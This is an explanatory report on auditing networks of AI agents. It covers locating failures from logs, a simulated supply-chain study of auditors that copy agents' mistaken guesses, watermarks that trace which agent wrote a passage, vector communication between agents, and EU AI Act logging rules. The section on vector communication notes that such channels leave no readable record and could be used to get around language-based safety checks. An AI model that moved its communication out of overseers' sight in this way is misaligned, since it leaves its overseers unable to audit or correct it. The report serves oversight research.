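The paper's headline gain of 76% is relative. Step accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, or about 29 more runs out of 220. Even with the full log, the method named the wrong step 70% of the time, and it had been given the correct answer to each task. Without those answers, its accuracy with the full log fell to 59% for naming the agent and 26% for naming the step.

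In the clinic example, a log of outputs would contain the reviewer's approval but not the input the reviewer received, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the reviewer missed the correct figure in the scanned report or never received the report.

Unlike most benchmarks, Chen and colleagues blame the checker if it was responsible for catching an earlier error and missed it. Applying this rule requires knowing what the checker was told to do and what it could see, so the rule may account for part of the benefit of recording inputs.

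### Six agents and one planted defect

An auditor investigating several companies may not get even a log of outputs. The companies are more likely to supply reports, which can mix observations with conclusions about who was at fault. Arslan tested how relying on such reports affects an audit, using a simulated supply chain with six steps: certifying raw materials, manufacturing, quality inspection, freight, intake at a distributor and intake at a shop.

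One agent handled each step and filed a report. In half of the runs, one of the first five steps introduced a defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing document. Each defective case was paired with an otherwise identical case without the defect, so Arslan could also measure false alarms. The agents saw the paperwork as it accumulated but not one another's reports, and each company's software limited its agents to their own tools.

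Arslan had preregistered the hypothesis that telling agents they were collectively responsible for reporting problems would make them worse at it, and that this effect would grow as the six steps were divided among more companies. The study measured performance as the alarm rate in defective cases minus the alarm rate in clean ones. It found no clear sign of such growth after 345,600 requests to each of two models. The estimate was +0.9 percentage points with GPT-4.1 mini (95% interval -3.9 to +5.6) and -1.8 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 (-4.8 to +1.1). These intervals rule out a large effect but not one of a few points.

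Another model, Qwen3-30B, then acted as an auditor and tried to name the step where each defect began. When GPT-4.1 mini had run the supply chain, the auditor was right 26.0% of the time when it read the agents' reports and 63.9% when it read the raw documents. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had run it, the figures were 63.2% and 63.3%.

The difference comes mostly from how accurately the agents themselves guessed where a defect began. Each report from an agent that raised an alarm could include a "suspected origin". When a document was missing, GPT-4.1 mini named the first step as the origin 95% of the time, regardless of where the defect began. Arslan therefore separated the cases in which at least one agent had named the true origin from those in which none had. Arslan then deleted the "suspected origin" field from the reports and changed nothing else.

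| Agents | Did any agent suspect the true origin? | Raw documents | Reports | Reports without the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 60.3% | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 76.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 69.4% | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 69.1% | 80.6% | 71.6% |

The auditor was right only 4.1% of the time, far below the 20% expected from random guessing among five possible origins. This was because it chose one of the agents' suspects about 94% of the time, and in these cases none of the suspects was the true origin. Without the field, it chose one of them only 3.4% of the time.

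The same reports therefore contained evidence that the auditor could use once it no longer saw the agents' conclusions. The raw documents still gave better results, so the reports didn't contain everything. Where the agents had been right, deleting their suspicions removed useful information and lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

With six companies and GPT-4.1 mini, agents correctly identified the origin of the defect 6.1% of the time when their own company was at fault and 37.2% when another was. The defect's position explains this difference, rather than company loyalty, because agents at the same positions did about as badly when a single company ran all six steps.

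### The break-even point

Whether to delete the field depends on how often the agents are wrong. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which no agent suspects the true origin. With GPT-4.1 mini's reports, deletion adds 41.2 percentage points of accuracy in those cases and costs 14.7 points in the others, so the net effect is

$$\Delta = 41.2q - 14.7(1-q).$$

This is zero when

$$q = \frac{14.7}{41.2 + 14.7} \approx 0.26.$$

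Deleting the agents' suggestions makes the auditor more accurate if they are wrong in more than about 26% of cases. If they are wrong in 10%, deletion lowers accuracy by about 9 points. GPT-4.1 mini's suggestions were wrong in 59.5%, so deleting them raises accuracy by about 19 points. Arslan's overall figures for the same agents show a smaller gain, from 26.0% to 35.5%. They aren't weighted averages of the two groups in the table, so they apparently cover a different set of cases.

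For Claude Haiku 4.5, deletion raises accuracy by 26.7 points when the agents are wrong and lowers it by 9.0 points when they are right, so it breaks even when the agents are wrong in about 25% of cases. Their suggestions were wrong in about 27% of cases. The formula therefore predicts almost no net effect, and the auditor's overall accuracy barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.5%.

The 26% threshold is a rough estimate. The 95% intervals for GPT-4.1 mini run from 35.3 to 46.9 points for the gain and from 4.9 to 25.5 points for the loss. Combining the extremes gives a break-even point between about 10% and 42%.

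The break-even point also changes with the auditor and the task. Arslan repeated the test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors. With GPT-4.1 mini's reports, deletion lowered these stronger auditors' scores by 30.0 and 17.5 points when the agents were right, which puts the break-even point above 30% for both. In a second simulation, about delivering software through six vendors, deletion raised scores by 47.7 and 61.1 points when the agents were wrong and did not detectably lower them when the agents were right, so the break-even point is close to zero.

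A company could estimate its own break-even point by planting known defects in test runs, auditing the reports with and without the field, and counting how often the agents suspect the right step. It would have to repeat the test if it changed the models or the kind of work. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so the software can hide the conclusions from the auditor without deleting them. The auditor could then commit to an answer before seeing what the agents suspected, and a person could investigate any disagreement. Arslan has not tested this procedure.

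### False alarms and leading questions

The auditor also depended on the agents when nothing was wrong. In 7,996 clean cases where no agent raised an alarm, it never alleged a defect. But when an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent company in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini's reports and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5's. An auditor like this mostly passes on the agents' judgments. When there was a defect, the auditor claimed to find one only about 40% of the time.

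In those tests, the auditor was told that there might be no defect. When Arslan instead used a prompt asserting that a defect existed, the auditor accepted this in 62.3% and 83.3% of the clean, silent cases. The assertion also made the auditor less accurate when it was true. With GPT-4.1 mini's reports, the auditor found the origin of real defects 26.0% of the time with the assertion and 38.2% with the neutral prompt. Someone using a model as an auditor should therefore ask whether there was a problem before asking which company caused it.

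### How much weight the experiment can bear

Only the test of shared responsibility was confirmatory. Arslan preregistered the comparison between reports and raw documents as a descriptive analysis, but the reports the auditor received differed from the preregistered plan. The split by whether the agents were right, the deletion of the field and the study of false alarms were exploratory.

The 41-point gain is unlikely to be a fluke, although flukes are more common in exploratory results because a researcher who makes many comparisons will find some large differences by chance. The gain rests on 5,864 episodes built from 480 base cases, and a rerun that shuffled the two versions of the reports together gave almost the same figure. The tests with stronger auditors and with software delivery followed protocols that Arslan had fixed before collecting the data, and the gain appeared in all six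 conditions, ranging from 8.5 to 61.1 points.

Some of the agents' free-text descriptions also named the culprit, so deleting the field may only have moved the auditor's attention to another copy of the answer. Excluding these cases left the gain at 41.2 points with GPT-4.1 mini's reports. With Claude Haiku 4.5's reports, the gain fell to 20.1 points, which is still substantial.

The size of the effect in a real supply chain is much less certain. The simulated cases had at most one defect with one definite origin, and no agent built on another agent's mistaken report. Real companies may also have lawyers review what they file. Arslan had to choose models that noticed enough defects to study. Five of seven other inexpensive models raised an alarm at fewer than 5% of the steps they examined. With models like those, an auditor would usually have no suspicions to copy and little other evidence.

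### A signature in the choice of words

Sometimes an auditor has only the final text, without even the reports. *When Only the Final Text Survives* proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a signal in the text as the agents write it. The method adapts watermarking, a technique for marking text as the work of an AI model, so that each agent leaves a different mark.

Each agent has a secret key. Before the agent chooses its next token, the software uses the key and the preceding text to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less. A reader wouldn't notice, but an auditor who holds all the keys can calculate how well each passage matches each agent's pattern. The auditor places a boundary where the best match changes from one agent to another.

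A simplified example shows why passage length matters. Suppose each key favors a random half of the vocabulary, and an agent picks favored tokens 60% of the time instead of 50%. In a passage of 64 tokens, about 38 will be favored under the right key and 32 under a wrong one. Since the standard deviation is 4, the auditor will often pick the wrong agent. With 256 tokens, the expected counts are 154 and 128 and the standard deviation is 8, so mistakes are much rarer. But a longer passage is more likely to contain the work of two agents. In the experiments, a window of 64 tokens gave the best results.

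In networks of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When GPT-5 mini was asked to divide the same text by author, it got at most 32% right. The best conventional statistical method that used no hidden signal reached 73% to 77%, which was 5 to 12 percentage points lower than the method with the signal. Marking the text with this signal had no clear effect on the agents' accuracy in two small math tests.

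The signal survived light editing. Accuracy fell by a relative 0.6% when the last quarter of the text was cut off, 2.4% when the text was translated into French and back, 5.3% when it was translated into Chinese and back, and 5.6% when a tenth of the segments were replaced with unmarked text. The auditor knew where each agent's passage began and ended in these tests, so the losses could be larger in practice. Heavier rewriting gradually removes the signal, and nobody in the study tried to erase or forge it. The method also works only if every company agrees to mark its agents' text and registers its keys with the auditor.

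A more basic limitation is that in many networks an orchestrator writes the final answer in its own words, so the whole text would carry the orchestrator's signal. In the clinic example, an auditor would learn that the orchestrator wrote the false sentence about infection rates, but not that the reader agent had misread the scan. The auditor could use the signal to identify a worker only if the network preserved that worker's wording.

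The researchers also tested whether the hidden signal could help find the cause of a failure. They removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and used the signal to restore them. A small model that read the whole log named the responsible agent in 54.3% of runs with the original names, 4.2% without names and 24.5% with the restored names. The 4.2% is low largely because the model had to give names that were no longer in the log. The 24.5% is about what guessing among four agents would achieve. Restoring the names raised the model's accuracy at finding the faulty step only from 9.7% to 10.7%.

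### Messages without words

A hidden signal needs text to carry it, but agents can also communicate without text. Normally, the sender turns its internal vectors (long lists of numbers) into words, and the receiver turns the words back into vectors. In vector communication, which researchers usually call latent communication, the software copies some of the sender's vectors directly into the receiver.

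Passing internal numbers between agents instead of text saves the time and cost of writing and rereading messages, and it can preserve details that words would leave out. It can also improve accuracy. The method in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) did better than text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair within one family of models. The simplest methods require the agents to share the same architecture, because a model usually can't interpret a different model's internal numbers.

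Most auditors don't face this problem yet. Agents in all deployed systems of this kind still exchange text, according to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (October 2026).

If agents start exchanging vectors instead of text, a log could store the vectors, but nobody could read them. Agents that write in a private code at least leave text to decipher, but direct transfer leaves none, as *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), which presents one such method, acknowledges that it could be used to get around safety checks that rely on language. Tampering would also be harder to see. A person might notice a change from "approve" to "reject" in a message, but not changes to a few thousand numbers. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark for detecting such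 changes.

Experiments can still reveal something about a message that nobody can read. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, gave a receiving model a vector message about the problem it was solving, a message about a different problem, or no message. On 60 difficult mathematics problems, the right message raised a small model's accuracy by 15.0 percentage points compared with no message, and a message about a different problem raised it by 8.3. Only 6.7 points of the gain therefore came from the message's information about the problem being solved. For a larger model, the right message raised accuracy by 10.0 points, but only 1.9 of those came from that information, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

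More than half of the apparent benefit of communication therefore didn't depend on the sender telling the receiver anything about the problem. Perhaps any message of the right form changes how the receiver reasons. An auditor who saw only that accuracy had improved would probably have assumed that the sender had passed on useful information. Swapping messages can test that assumption, but it doesn't reveal what a message means, and it requires the saved vectors and access to the receiving model.

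An auditor can compare a written claim with a document, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what determines its actions. If the reader agent in the clinic example had sent vectors instead of text, no message in the log would have contained the number 48.

### What the law requires companies to record

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rule on logging. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, including those used in decisions about jobs, credit and law enforcement, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The rule was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for these uses. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European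 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard has appeared so far, on quality management.

Since August 2, 2026, people affected by certain high-risk decisions have had a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, as Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*. Providers have had to investigate serious incidents since the same date, and until they inform the authorities, they may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

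Suppose a bank uses a network to assess loan applications. One company's agent checks the applicant's identity, another's estimates their income, and the bank's orchestrator recommends a decision. An applicant rejected today can ask the bank for an explanation. But until December 2027, the AI Act doesn't require any of the three companies to keep a log showing which agent's output led to the rejection. Record-keeping rules for financial firms might require one, but legislators didn't write those rules with networks of agents in mind.

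Even after 2027, the Act won't expressly require companies to log what agents send one another. Mahale found that the words "agent", "multi-agent" and "orchestration" don't appear in its provisions on documentation and record-keeping. The Act treats a network as one AI system. The system's logs must help people identify risks and monitor its operation, and a provider could argue that logging inputs, outputs and error rates is enough. The technical documentation must explain how the components feed into one another, but only in general, so it wouldn't show what happened in one applicant's case.

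The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The list doesn't include messages between agents. A European standard on logging could require more. A draft was open for public comment until August 2026, but its contents aren't public.

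Some providers will arguably need to log these exchanges anyway, because the Act separately requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. That requirement applies from the same dates as the logging rule. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the letter of the recording duty and still contain too little information to support oversight. If a bank employee must decide whether to overrule the network, and the decision depends on which agent supplied the income estimate, a log that omits the source may not be enough. No court has had the chance to rule on this.

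Voluntary guidance is more specific. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from the nonprofit OWASP, under which logs should include the context of each session and, for important actions, who approved them and when. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that logs for agents must let an auditor reconstruct a whole chain of decisions and actions, including work passed to subagents. It also describes a Chinese governance framework under which operators of large models should log system and user activity.

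Logs may also be missing because the AI Act requires companies to keep them for only six months, compared with ten years for technical documentation, and only if the logs are under their control. If an applicant complains after eight months, the bank might still have its orchestrator's log while the other two companies have lawfully deleted theirs. A bank that wants to answer such complaints should require each company by contract to record what its agent received as well as what it sent, and to keep the record for a set period.
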